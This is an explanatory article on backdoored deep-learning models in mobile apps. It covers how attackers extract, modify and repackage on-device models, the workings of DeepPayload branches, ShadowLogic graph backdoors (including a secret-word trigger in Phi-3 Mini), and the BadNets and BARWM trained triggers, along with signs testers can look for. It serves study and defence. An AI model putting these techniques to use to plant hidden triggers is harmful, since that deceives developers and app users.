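# Backdoored deep-learning models in mobile apps: how they work, why they pass ordinary checks, and how to test for them

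## Deep-learning models in mobile apps and how they can be tampered with

A deep-learning model is a neural network, a large set of simple mathematical operations whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Mobile apps use these models to recognise faces, read bank cards, sort photos and flag unwanted images. Some apps send the user's data to a server and run the model there. Others use an on-device model, which the app stores as a file and runs on the phone. Anyone who can access that file can change it. An attacker can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing when a particular object or pattern appears. The model still works normally on almost everything else users show it, so ordinary use of the app gives little sign that anyone has tampered with the model.

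Developers have practical reasons for running models on the phone. Google, whose LiteRT software runs many of them, lists five: no wait for a server's reply, no personal data leaving the device, no need for a connection, small files and low power use. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 46,753 Android apps, adds that running models on the phone reduces the load on the developer's servers. In that survey, 1,341 apps called a server-side model from Google, Amazon or Baidu, mostly for speech and language, and the researchers saw no security-critical use among them. Face recognition and liveness detection (checking that the camera sees a live person and not a photograph) tended to run on the phone. The models most worth attacking are therefore often on hardware that the developer does not control. Google claims in *Build once, run everywhere* that more than 250,000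 apps use LiteRT.

### What the file contains and where it sits

A model file holds a model graph and weights. The graph is the network of operations that turns an input into an output. For example, a photo goes in as a grid of pixel values, passes through dozens of operations and comes out as a list of scores, one per category. The weights are the learned numbers those operations use. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* that the category names are usually in a separate text or JSON file beside the model. (A check that covers only the model would therefore miss an edited list of names.) They also observe that the rest of the app only gives the model an input and receives an output. Nothing in the app monitors the computation in between, so a replacement that accepts the same inputs and returns outputs of the same form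 will usually work in the app.

TensorFlow, Google's general deep-learning framework, saves models as .pb files. Google has renamed the mobile version, TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), to LiteRT, but research papers, including recent ones, mostly still call it TFLite. Google still describes a LiteRT model as a .tflite file in a compact format called FlatBuffers. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TFLite powers nearly half of all apps that use deep learning. Competing frameworks include Apple's Core ML and Tencent's NCNN. Google also has a separate format, .litertlm, for generative models.

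File names are an unreliable way to identify model files. The most common suffix Sun and colleagues found for model files was the generic .bin, and 24 of the 100 apps they checked by hand followed no clear naming convention.

An Android app arrives as an APK, an archive that free tools can unpack. Most models are in its assets or res/raw folder, according to Wei and colleagues. Google Play also offers "AI packs", which contain only models and can arrive with the app, shortly afterwards or on demand, according to Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*. An auditor therefore needs to know how an app's model is delivered before deciding which file to examine.

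To produce a TFLite file, a developer usually trains a TensorFlow model or takes an existing one, converts it, often quantises it (stores its numbers at lower precision, such as 8-bit integers, to make it run faster) and packages the result. Huang and colleagues call the converted file strictly read-only, and the standard tools cannot edit or retrain it. However, its layout follows a public schema, which Huang and colleagues used to build an editable copy. Wei and colleagues rebuilt extracted models in a form they could retrain.

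### What a backdoor is

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021), an experiment on Android apps, defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern in a model that makes the model produce an attacker's chosen output if and only if the input contains a trigger. Its example is an image classifier that labels any picture containing an apple as "dog" and labels every other picture correctly. The apple is the trigger and "dog" is the target output. In a model that scores payments, the trigger could be a particular combination of amount, merchant and time.

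Two measurements describe how well a backdoor works. Suppose that the untouched classifier names 900 of 1,000 ordinary animal photos correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that it gets right, is 90%. The backdoored version gets 892 right, or 89.2%. Now a tester who happens to know the trigger adds an apple to 500 photos of animals other than dogs, and 465 of them come back as "dog". The attack success rate is 93%. Photos of dogs stay out of the count because "dog" would be the right answer for them anyway. For a model f, an input x with true answer y, a trigger t and a target output c:

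- clean accuracy = the share of ordinary inputs for which f(x) = y
- attack success rate = the share of inputs with y ≠ c for which f(x ⊕ t) = c, where x ⊕ t means x with the trigger added

Real backdoors do not fully meet the "if and only if" condition in the definition. They miss some triggers and sometimes activate on an input that contains none, which is called a false activation. Li and colleagues attribute the small loss of accuracy in their altered models to false activations, so the eight extra mistakes in the example could be a sign of a backdoor. However, a routine model update could easily cause that many too.

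A backdoor attack manipulates the model as well as its inputs (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022), whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted so that an unaltered model gets it wrong. A weakness to adversarial examples is present in the developer's own copy, and checking the file's history won't remove it. If someone added a backdoor after release, a tester can look for the change by comparing the file with a trusted copy, meaning a version of known origin that there is reason to believe is clean. But if the backdoor was already in the model when the developer obtained it, the developer's original contains it too.

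### Where the file can be altered

How much a trusted copy is worth thus depends on where the alteration happened. There are five main places.

| Point of alteration | Who has access | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model from outside | Its author or supplier, or whoever controls the download page | Developer and user |
| Training or conversion | Staff, contractors, suppliers of training data, an intruder on the build machines | Developer and user; only the user if the developer is responsible |
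| Repackaged app | Anyone who can download the app | The user who installs the copy; the developer instead, if the phone's owner made it |
| Download at run time | Whoever controls the server or the connection to it | Developer and user |
| Shared storage on the phone | Another app that can write to that storage | Developer and user |

App developers commonly use models made by others. Google's documentation directs developers to Kaggle and Hugging Face, two public sites for sharing models, for ready-made .tflite files. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted liveness model in 81 apps. Commercial models are harder to inspect than public ones because the developer licenses the model as a black box, and the encryption that protects the supplier's property also makes it harder for the customer to examine.

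A backdoor that comes from an outside model, or from the developer's own training or conversion steps, is already in the app when the developer signs it. Checking that the signature and the app are genuine therefore does not detect the backdoor.

Repackaging means unpacking a released app, swapping the model and rebuilding the archive, as Li and colleagues did with 54 apps. It requires no access to the developer's systems, but an attacker who wants to reach strangers must also get the altered copy onto their phones. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps*, a summary of that experiment, notes that in practice this would take a supply chain compromise, which is a serious obstacle. An attacker who owns the phone can avoid it by installing the altered app on purpose. For example, a customer might want a payment app's face check to accept an accomplice, or a fraud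 model on the phone to pass a bad transaction. This would deceive the developer, or the bank behind the app, if its servers accept the phone's result without a check of their own.

If an app downloads its model at run time, inspecting the installation package can miss the model. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning libraries but no model, and concluded that these apps must download one later. Li and colleagues describe how an attacker could intercept such a download, or use a malicious app to find and replace a model in the phone's external storage. Both attacks rely on how some apps handle their files, but Li and colleagues tested neither, so their experiment does not show how many apps are vulnerable.

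### How exposed app models are

The survey by Sun and colleagues is several years old but is still the broadest count described here. They collected apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 with on-device models, about 3% of the total. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the 6,522 models found, 4,254 had no protection. The paper gives this share as 77%, but its own numbers work out at 65%. Encryption often failed too, because an app has to decrypt a model before running it. The researchers read phone memory at that moment and recovered 18 distinct models used by 347 apps.

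Huang and colleagues provide the most useful recent evidence, although they set out to protect models. Their tool, THEMIS, writes an ownership mark into a model already in an app so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. The mark is itself a backdoor, because it makes the model give a prearranged answer to inputs that carry a secret pattern. Among 63,121 Google Play apps in categories where image recognition is common, the researchers found 403 with TFLite models. These apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The researchers extracted all of the unencrypted models and about 90% of the encrypted ones, then rewrote the models and rebuilt the apps. In 327 of the 403 apps (81.14%), the app still ran and the model gave the prearranged answer when the pattern was present. The rest failed because the app resisted repackaging or because the researchers could not work out how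 it decrypted its model.

This is strong evidence that an outsider can rewrite the model in most such apps without breaking them. The 81% figure does not measure how often attacks would succeed, though, because Huang and colleagues designed the tool for an app store working with developers' permission and did not need to get an altered app past a store's checks or persuade anyone to install it.

The surveys also do not show that protection has become worse since 2020. In the later collection, 98% of the models were unencrypted, but it covered only one framework and one store, and that store already had the lowest rate of protection in the earlier survey. Other recent work also suggests that protection is weak, but does not establish whether it is getting worse. Wei and colleagues extracted 89 TensorFlow and TFLite models from a collection of 38,387 apps, and *DEMISTIFY*, a 2024 study of model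 theft, found that developers' protective measures were still insufficient.

All of these figures are for Android and cannot be assumed to hold for iPhones, which have a different package format and different distribution rules. Downloading models at run time is an entry point on both platforms. Sun and colleagues note that Apple's Core ML supports it.

### Whether it has happened outside experiments

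MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the DeepPayload experiment as case AML.CS0013. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case, labels it an exercise by researchers and dates it to 18 January 2021. The AI Vulnerability Database also has an entry, which lists cash recognition, parental control, face authentication and financial services among the affected uses (AVID, 2023). That entry is classed as an "ATLAS Case Study" and cites the same paper, so both catalogues describe the same experiment.

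*MalModel* (2025) studies a different kind of attack, in which malware is hidden in the model file and the harm comes from the malicious program rather than from a false prediction. The attack reportedly succeeded on 41% of apps with on-device models, but that figure doesn't measure how many are vulnerable to a backdoor.

Neither the two catalogue entries nor the studies by Li, Wei, Huang and their colleagues report a publicly released app that contained a backdoored prediction model. The researchers made the altered models themselves and did not search app stores for models altered by others, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such app exists.

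## Backdoors added as an extra branch to the model

An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model by leaving the existing network unchanged and adding a second, much smaller one beside it, as Li and colleagues did in DeepPayload. The small network detects the trigger, and a few arithmetic operations then select which answer the model outputs. The attacker does not need the original training data or any knowledge of how the original model works. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) calls backdoors of this general kind "architectural" because the hidden behaviour comes from the structure of the model graph rather than the weights.

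### How the branch works

A photo that enters the altered model follows two paths. The original network produces its usual list of scores, and a trigger detector produces a single number indicating whether the trigger is present. The attacker trains this detector separately, on pictures with and without the trigger, so the same detector can be added to many models. It can be very small. When Wei and colleagues rebuilt the attack, their detector had five convolution layers (which respond to local patterns in an image), five pooling layers (which shrink the result) and one final layer that combined everything into a decision.

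The two paths meet at a selector just before the output. If m is 1 when the detector has found the trigger and 0 when it has not, the selector computes:

output = m × target + (1 − m) × original

Suppose a classifier labels photos as cat, dog or rabbit. For a photo of a cat, the original network gives the scores 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The attacker wants "dog", so the target output is 0, 1, 0.

- With no trigger, m = 0. The selector computes 0 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the app reports a cat.
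- With the trigger, m = 1. The selector computes 1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0 × (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) = (0, 1, 0), and the app reports a dog.

The selector works only if m is exactly 0 or 1. An m of 0.5 would mix the two answers into (0.40, 0.575, 0.025). The selector uses multiplication and addition where a programmer would normally write an "if" statement. Almost every neural network uses these operations, so the software that runs the model on the phone can be expected to accept them.

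A tester can look for a simple branch of this kind by opening the model file in a graph viewer such as Netron. The branch appears as a second path that leaves the input, bypasses the main network and rejoins it at the end. Near that junction is a stored constant with as many numbers as the model has outputs. Neither feature alone proves there is a backdoor, and Childress and colleagues point out that paths that split and rejoin are a normal part of widely used designs. A short path that can replace the final answer is much harder to explain as part of a legitimate design.

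When m = 1, the formula removes the original network's contribution, so every photo that activates the backdoor gets exactly the same scores. Identical scores for different photos are therefore a sign of this backdoor, because an ordinary classifier almost never produces them.

### How reliably the trigger works

Li and colleagues tested three triggers on photos from 30 users: an icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter and a face mask. For the icon, precision, the share of activations in which the trigger was present, was 97.4%. Recall, the share of photos with the trigger that activated the detector, was 89.3% for the icon but only 73.2% for the face mask and 58.1% for the handwritten letter, probably because masks and handwriting vary more than an icon does.

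The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's overall accuracy, which also counts photos without the trigger that the detector correctly ignored. The icon's results match this figure if half of the photos contained the icon. With 1,000 photos that contain the icon and 1,000 that don't, a recall of 89.3% means 893 correct activations, and a precision of 97.4% then implies about 24 false ones. The detector is right on 893 + 976 = 1,869 of the 2,000 photos, or about 93.5%, and more than half of those correct results come from photos without the icon.

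Recall is the closest of these figures to the attack success rate, because the selector always returns the target output once the detector activates. Recall was 89% for the best trigger and 58% for the worst.

Even a recall of 58% may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.419³, or about 93%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since the same person would be holding the same piece of paper in the same light. Still, low recall offers little protection if an app allows unlimited retries.

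### What the branch does to clean accuracy

Li and colleagues also added the branch to five widely used image models. It slowed each prediction by less than 2 milliseconds and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, changes too small for a user to notice.

The loss of accuracy is informative, though, because it gives an estimate of how often the backdoor activates by mistake. Let A be the clean accuracy of the original model, q the false activation rate, and p the share of ordinary inputs for which the target output happens to be correct. On a share 1 − q of inputs, the altered model answers exactly as the original did. On the remaining share q, it gives the target output. If false activations are equally common on inputs that the original gets right and on those it gets wrong, then:

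new clean accuracy = A(1 − q) + pq

With 1,000 equally common categories, p is 0.001 and the last term hardly matters. This leaves:

new clean accuracy ≈ A(1 − q), so q ≈ 1 − (new clean accuracy ÷ A)

One of the five models fell from 65.3% to 64.2%, which gives a q of about 1.7%. If half of the users' photos contained the icon, as assumed above, the false activation rate on their photos was similar, at 2.4%.

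Although the false-activation rate is only 1.7%, every false activation produces the same answer. On 50,000 test pictures spread evenly over 1,000 categories, the model would wrongly label about 850 pictures as "dog", a category that should contain about 50. A tester who counts how often each answer appears would almost certainly notice the excess, but overall accuracy would drop by only about one point.

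The short formula does not work when the model has few outputs or the target output is usually correct. For example, a fraud model might be 98% accurate on payments that are 99% legitimate, with "legitimate" as the target output. A false activation rate of 5% would then raise its clean accuracy slightly, to 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 98.05%.

### A rerun with much worse results

Wei and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 as a baseline for their own method, which retrains the weights instead of adding a branch. They attacked four models and tested them on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The fourth column below gives the result of applying the short formula to their results.

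| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Implied false activation rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.07% | 62.33% | 8.4% | 68.41% |
| NASNetMobile | 71.18% | 63.38% | 11.0% | 68.42% |
| ResNet50 | 68.08% | 31.36% | 53.9% | 87.50% |
| VGG16 | 64.28% | 29.24% | 54.5% | 87.50% |

Some of the gap between these figures and the original ones comes from the choice of trigger. Wei and colleagues used a handwritten "T", and their detector was 83.46% accurate. A handwritten letter also had the lowest recall in the original tests, so the attack was a weaker baseline for their own method than it would have been with the on-screen icon. The choice of trigger does not explain why ResNet50 and VGG16 lost more than half of their accuracy while the two smaller models lost much less.

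Wei and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 and VGG16 are deeper and more complex, and that the added branch may disrupt the features they extract, which are the intermediate patterns a network uses to reach its answer. This is hard to reconcile with the attack's design. The branch runs beside the original network and changes none of its intermediate values, and when m = 0, the selector passes on the original scores unchanged. If the branch was built as described, it can lower accuracy only by activating when it should not.

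A likelier cause is that the detector received numbers on the wrong scale. This is an inference from the published figures and not something that Wei and colleagues report. Image files usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and a model expects the app to convert these values in a particular way first. In Keras, a common toolkit for building models, the conversion differs between models:

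- For ResNet, TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.resnet.preprocess_input* reverses the order of the colours and subtracts an average from each, without scaling the result. The values still span 255 units.
- The Keras source file *imagenet utils* applies the same unscaled conversion to ResNet50 and VGG16.
- For MobileNetV2, the source file *mobilenet v2* specifies values between −1 and 1, a span of only 2 units.

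The detector receives the same input as the model it is attached to. If Wei and colleagues trained one detector on values between −1 and 1 and then attached it to the standard Keras version of ResNet50, its input would have had a range more than 100 times too wide, with red and blue swapped, so frequent false activations would not be surprising.

The attack success rates also support this explanation. They are almost identical for MobileNetV2 and NASNetMobile, and identical for ResNet50 and VGG16. A detector's result depends only on its weights and its input, so the same detector should perform equally well in any two models that receive their pictures in the same form. NASNetMobile fits this explanation if its inputs were also scaled. On equal numbers of pictures with and without the trigger, the MobileNetV2 figures correspond to a detector that is right about 80% of the time, which is close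 to the reported accuracy of 83.46%, while the ResNet50 figures correspond to only about 67%.

The match isn't perfect, because identical detectors with identical inputs should have the same false activation rate, and these rates are 8.4% and 11.0%. The formula is an approximation, which may account for the difference. A simple, direct test would be to run the detector alone on clean pictures prepared in both ways and count the activations.

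A large model with an added branch need not lose 35 points of accuracy. A loss that big would suggest a faulty backdoor, and the attacker would probably notice it before the tester did. Wei and colleagues also added the branch to 11 models extracted from real apps, where average clean accuracy fell only from 91.22% to 87.90%. The average attack success rate was 83.88%, ranging from 63.91% for a banknote recogniser to 91.88% for a model that identifies plant seedlings. A model that recognises retinal diseases had a clean accuracy of 99.00% both before and after the attack, although the trigger worked 87.07% of the time.

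### How many apps accepted an altered model

Li and colleagues crawled 43,507 apps from Google Play, found 116 with deep-learning models and altered 54 of them, or 47%. The attack failed on the other 62, but those apps are not necessarily well protected, since a tool can also fail on a model it cannot read.

Li and colleagues counted an app as successfully altered if it still ran with the new model inside, and they demonstrated misbehaviour in three of the 54 apps that met this standard. The other 51 could still have stopped the attack, for example by cropping the trigger out of the photo before the model received it, or by requiring the same answer from several frames in a row. The study is good evidence that these apps did not check their model before running it, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have achieved anything useful in all 54.

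The file format seems to be a minor obstacle. Li and colleagues say their attack is suitable for both TensorFlow and TFLite, but Wei and colleagues found a description only for TensorFlow and no working version for TFLite. Of the 89 models they had collected, 80 were in TFLite format, so they converted TFLite models to TensorFlow, added the branch and converted them back. The conversion affected neither normal performance nor the attack success rate.

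Access is a bigger obstacle. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a review of attacks on mobile models in *SoK*, still list DeepPayload as a representative backdoor attack, but they class it as requiring control over both the model and its input. They also conclude that many attacks on mobile models rely on strong assumptions about how an app is deployed.

### ShadowLogic: a branch without a trained detector

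In 2024 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI models, described a related technique called ShadowLogic. DeepPayload uses a trained network to recognise the trigger, but ShadowLogic does not need one because the operations it adds can check the input directly, for example for a pure red pixel.

HiddenLayer demonstrated the technique on three kinds of model. In ResNet, an image classifier, a red square in the corner of a picture changed the label to "tench", a fish. This worked on all 11 pictures in the published table, and the same pictures without the square kept their correct labels. In YOLO, which locates objects in images and video, the backdoor removed a person from the results whenever a cup was also in view. In Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, a secret word made the model produce a prearranged sentence. These demonstrations used only a few examples and don't give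 an attack success rate that can be compared with DeepPayload's.

In the YOLO case, the trigger is a combination of the model's own detections, and the branch starts near the end of the graph. A tester who examines only the paths that leave the input would miss it. The trigger is also an everyday scene, so nobody has to edit an image to activate the backdoor. A second ResNet example changed every "German shepherd" label to "Pomeranian". That backdoor is easier to catch, since any accuracy test that reports results by category would show that the model always mislabels German shepherds.

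A year later, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested whether such a branch survives the changes developers routinely make to a model. In *Persistent Backdoors*, their study for HiddenLayer, they added one to a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person, so that a red square triggered the output "not a person". They converted the altered model to ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for its graphics chips. The backdoor still worked after both conversions.

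They then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on new data, as a developer might to adapt it to a particular task. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy that they had backdoored by training it on mislabelled pictures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Target output on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Extra branch | 76.77% | 100% |
| Extra branch, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
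| Backdoor from training | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Backdoor from training, after fine-tuning on clean data | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu's results suggest that the trained backdoor lost all of its effect after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy answered "not a person" on 35.68% of the pictures with the red square. The original model, which had no backdoor, did so on 36.16% of them because it makes many mistakes. Ring and Divyanshu describe the backdoor as having lost more than half of its effect.

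The branch survived because fine-tuning adjusts weights, and a fixed check for a colour has none. DeepPayload's detector is a trained network with its own weights, so fine-tuning that also changed those weights could weaken it.

In the second row, clean accuracy did not change at all, so the false activation rate is at or near zero. In a model with a DeepPayload branch, a tester could look for one answer appearing too often on ordinary inputs, because the learned detector sometimes mistakes those inputs for the trigger. A check for an exact pattern of pixels makes practically no such mistakes, so a tester is unlikely to see this sign. The exact check gives the attacker less flexibility, since an exact colour value is easy to put into an uploaded image file but difficult to reproduce through a phone camera.

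These results all come from the vendor, HiddenLayer, whose 2025 article ends by recommending its own scanner. Trade press coverage such as SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* attributes the claims to the company and adds no tests. The basic claim is still credible because it follows from how model graphs work and resembles what Li and colleagues had already shown. The evidence on persistence is narrower, since it comes from one small model with two possible answers and a short round of fine-tuning, and neither conversion was to TFLite. Childress and colleagues write that ShadowLogic persisted through full retraining on ImageNet, but HiddenLayer's two articles report no such experiment.

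### Branches that are harder to see

Someone who opens the graph and knows what to look for can find the branches described so far fairly easily, but attackers can make them less obvious. Childress and colleagues distinguish a separate path, like DeepPayload's, from designs in which the hidden logic shares layers with the normal computation or is spread over several places in the graph. In a spread-out design, no single part looks malicious.

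People also miss branches that are barely hidden. Childress and colleagues cite a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added sub-graph. Reading a graph once, with nothing to compare it to, is therefore a weak check.

Automated scanners, by contrast, can flag structures that may be harmless. Protect AI, another security company, scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. These findings cover all kinds of problems, and Childress and colleagues do not give a separate number for added branches. One file flagged for a suspected architectural backdoor was SoccerTwos.onnx, a publicly available model. According to Childress and colleagues, no public analysis has yet shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches in such files.

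## Backdoors trained into the weights

An attacker who can retrain a model can backdoor it without adding a branch. Retraining changes the weights until the existing layers do their normal job and also respond to the trigger. The layers and connections stay the same, so the altered file looks normal in a graph viewer.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the model's score for the labeled category. If the label is "cat" and the model scores "cat" at 0.80, the loss is 0.22. If the score is 0.15, the loss is 1.90.

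To train a backdoor, the attacker mixes two kinds of examples. Ordinary photos keep their correct labels, while photos with the trigger all get the target output as their label. Wei and colleagues write the resulting objective as the sum of two losses. For a model f with loss ℓ, it is:

minimise Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), c)

The first sum covers ordinary inputs x with their true answers y. The second covers inputs with the trigger t added, except those whose true answer is already the target output c.

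Suppose a classifier scores a cat photo at 0.80 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog", and the attacker wants the trigger to produce "dog". Before the attack, adding the trigger doesn't change the scores. The loss is 0.22 on the plain photo, where the target is "cat", and 1.90 on the photo with the trigger, where the target is "dog". After training, the model might score the plain photo at 0.78 for "cat" and the triggered photo at 0.97 for "dog". The loss on the plain photo rises slightly to 0.25, while the loss on the triggered photo falls to 0.03. The model still labels the plain photo a cat, so the small drop in its score does not affect clean accuracy.

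Both losses can be low at once because no input has two different labels. The network only has to learn one more distinction, between pictures with the trigger and pictures without it. Large networks usually have enough capacity for this because, as Wei and colleagues note, they often have far more weights than training examples. If the network is small, or the trigger resembles ordinary content, the two goals require conflicting changes to the same weights, and clean accuracy falls.

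### BadNets

This kind of attack originated with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In the paper's scenario, a customer specifies a model's architecture, pays an outside company to train it, and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on the customer's own test data. A dishonest company can't add a branch, because that would change the architecture. The researchers asked whether training alone could fit a trigger detector into the specified layers.

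They first used a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the original 0.5%, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a related version that misread every digit as the next one, some of the first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger, which made them a rough equivalent of the separate trigger detector that DeepPayload adds to a network.

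The second experiment used American road signs, and the triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The original model was 90.0% accurate, and the three backdoored models were 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accurate. When a stop sign had the trigger on it, the backdoored models classified it as a speed-limit sign between 90.3% and 94.2% of the time.

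One category changed more than the averages show. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the target output, fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the bomb model and by 5.4 and 3.6 points in the other two. A tester with the original model's results by category could notice this drop even if overall accuracy looked acceptable.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photo is enough to show that a physical trigger can work, but not to estimate how often it does.

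### BARWM: retraining a model taken from an app

The BadNets attacker controls the original training. Wei and colleagues developed BARWM ("Backdoor Attack against Real-World Models") for an attacker who has only the finished model file from a released app.

The format of mobile model files is read-only, so the researchers extracted the layers and weights and used them to rebuild the model in Keras. They checked that both versions gave the same outputs for the same inputs. They then retrained the rebuilt model on pictures with and without the trigger and converted it back to its mobile format, with its graph unchanged.

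The researchers didn't have the developers' training data, so they collected substitute pictures based on the category names supplied with each app. They extracted 89 models, 40 of which classified images, but could attack only the 11 whose purpose and category names were clear. Encrypting the category names would therefore make the attack harder, but an attacker could still work them out by showing the model pictures of known objects and examining its outputs.

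BARWM creates its trigger with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something else. An encoder network hides a short text in a picture by making small changes to the pixels, and these changes serve as the trigger. A decoder network learns to recover the text. The two networks train together so that the changes stay faint but the decoder can still read them.

The changes depend on the picture, so every picture has a different trigger. A tester who recovers the trigger from one picture does not have the trigger for the next. But the triggers must have something in common, or the model could not recognise them in pictures it had never seen.

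To activate the backdoor, the attacker has to run a picture through the encoder before the app's model receives it. This is easy if the attacker uploads an image file to an app on their own phone. It is much harder on someone else's phone because, as Huang and colleagues point out in their 2026 review, the user normally controls what goes into the model.

### What the attack costs in accuracy

On the 11 app models, average clean accuracy was 91.22% before the attack and 91.15% after it. The average attack success rate was 96.38%, and the lowest for any model was 86.39%.

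The tiny change in average accuracy comes from larger gains and losses that cancel out. Five models improved, by up to 2.99 points for a traffic-sign model. Six got worse, and a model that identifies pneumonia fell from 90.06% to 85.26%. Wei and colleagues suggest that some models improved because retraining also taught them about the clean pictures. If so, the average understates how much accuracy the backdoor removes, because the original models had no such training. It would be fairer to compare the backdoored models with copies retrained on the same pictures without triggers. The developers' own test data might also show a larger drop.

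Tests on four standard ImageNet models show that adding a backdoor can reduce a model's accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also backdoored these models in the BadNets style, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Change in clean accuracy, BARWM | Attack success rate, BARWM | Change in clean accuracy, BadNets | Attack success rate, BadNets |
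|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | −6.80 points | 93.25% | −10.42 points | 88.89% |
| NASNetMobile | 5.3 | −8.81 points | 95.70% | −11.50 points | 95.36% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | −2.69 points | 94.91% | −4.24 points | 91.28% |
| VGG16 | 138.4 | −4.23 points | 89.50% | −5.81 points | 92.06% |

The two small models, which are designed for phones, lost the most. This fits the spare-capacity explanation, although VGG16 lost more than ResNet50 despite being over five times as large. BadNets caused a larger loss than BARWM on all four models, even though a white square should be easier to learn than a faint pattern. The difficulty of learning the trigger therefore can't explain all of the loss, and some of it may come from the retraining itself.

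Most of the 89 app models were also based on MobileNet, so small size alone can't explain the ImageNet losses either. A likely reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while many of the app models have a narrow task, such as recognising banknotes, that leaves more of a small network free for the backdoor. A developer who knows the original accuracy of a broad classifier on a phone should easily notice a loss of 7 to 9 points, but a customer without that figure couldn't tell that accuracy had dropped.

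On the eleven app models, BARWM's average attack success rate was only 1.04 points higher than BadNets' 95.34%. Almost all of that gap comes from the retinal-disease model, on which BARWM succeeded 100% of the time and BadNets 88.80%; the averages for the other ten are practically equal. The main benefit of BARWM's more elaborate trigger is that it is harder to see.

### How well the trigger is hidden

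Wei and colleagues used two standard measures of how closely a picture with the trigger resembles the original. The first, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the average squared difference between matching pixels, the mean squared error (MSE):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² ÷ MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. The result is in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller difference. BARWM's 26.40 dB on ImageNet corresponds to an MSE of about 149, or a typical change of about 12 out of 255 per pixel.

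PSNR takes no account of where the changes are. The second measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] ÷ [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two pictures, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances (how much the brightness varies within each), and σ₁₂ is their covariance (how closely the variations match). C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Two identical pictures score 1. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on progressively smaller and blurrier copies and multiplies the weighted results. Wei and colleagues used five scales.

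| Trigger, on ImageNet pictures | PSNR | Typical change per pixel, out of 255 | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARWM's hidden text | 26.40 dB | 12 | 0.932 |
| Random faint noise | 20.94 dB | 23 | 0.927 |
| DeepPayload's handwritten "T" | 19.72 dB | 26 | 0.836 |
| BadNets' white square | 15.04 dB | 45 | 0.902 |

The third column is calculated from the PSNR. BARWM beats random noise clearly on PSNR but by only 0.005 on MS-SSIM, which is meant to be closer to human vision. A change of 12 levels is about 5% of the full range and could be visible on a plain background such as a clear sky. The researchers show examples in which the trigger is hard to see, but they did not test whether people could pick out the altered pictures.

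These measurements cover only the picture, so they do not show whether a tester could find the backdoor in the model. Wei and colleagues argue that existing defences have more trouble detecting triggers that differ between pictures, but they ran no backdoor detector on their models. They base their claim that the model itself is well hidden on its unchanged graph. But retraining changes the weights, and a comparison with a trusted copy would reveal this.

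### Whether a faint trigger survives a camera

Wei and colleagues give the example of a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone when the trigger appears in the scene, but they tested the trigger only in digital image files. A camera adds blur, noise, compression and changes of angle and light, which could destroy a faint pattern. To support their example, they cite StegaStamp, the steganography method they used, which hides text that a decoder can read even after someone prints and photographs the picture. But a backdoored classifier may not respond to what remains of the pattern, even if StegaStamp's decoder can still read it.

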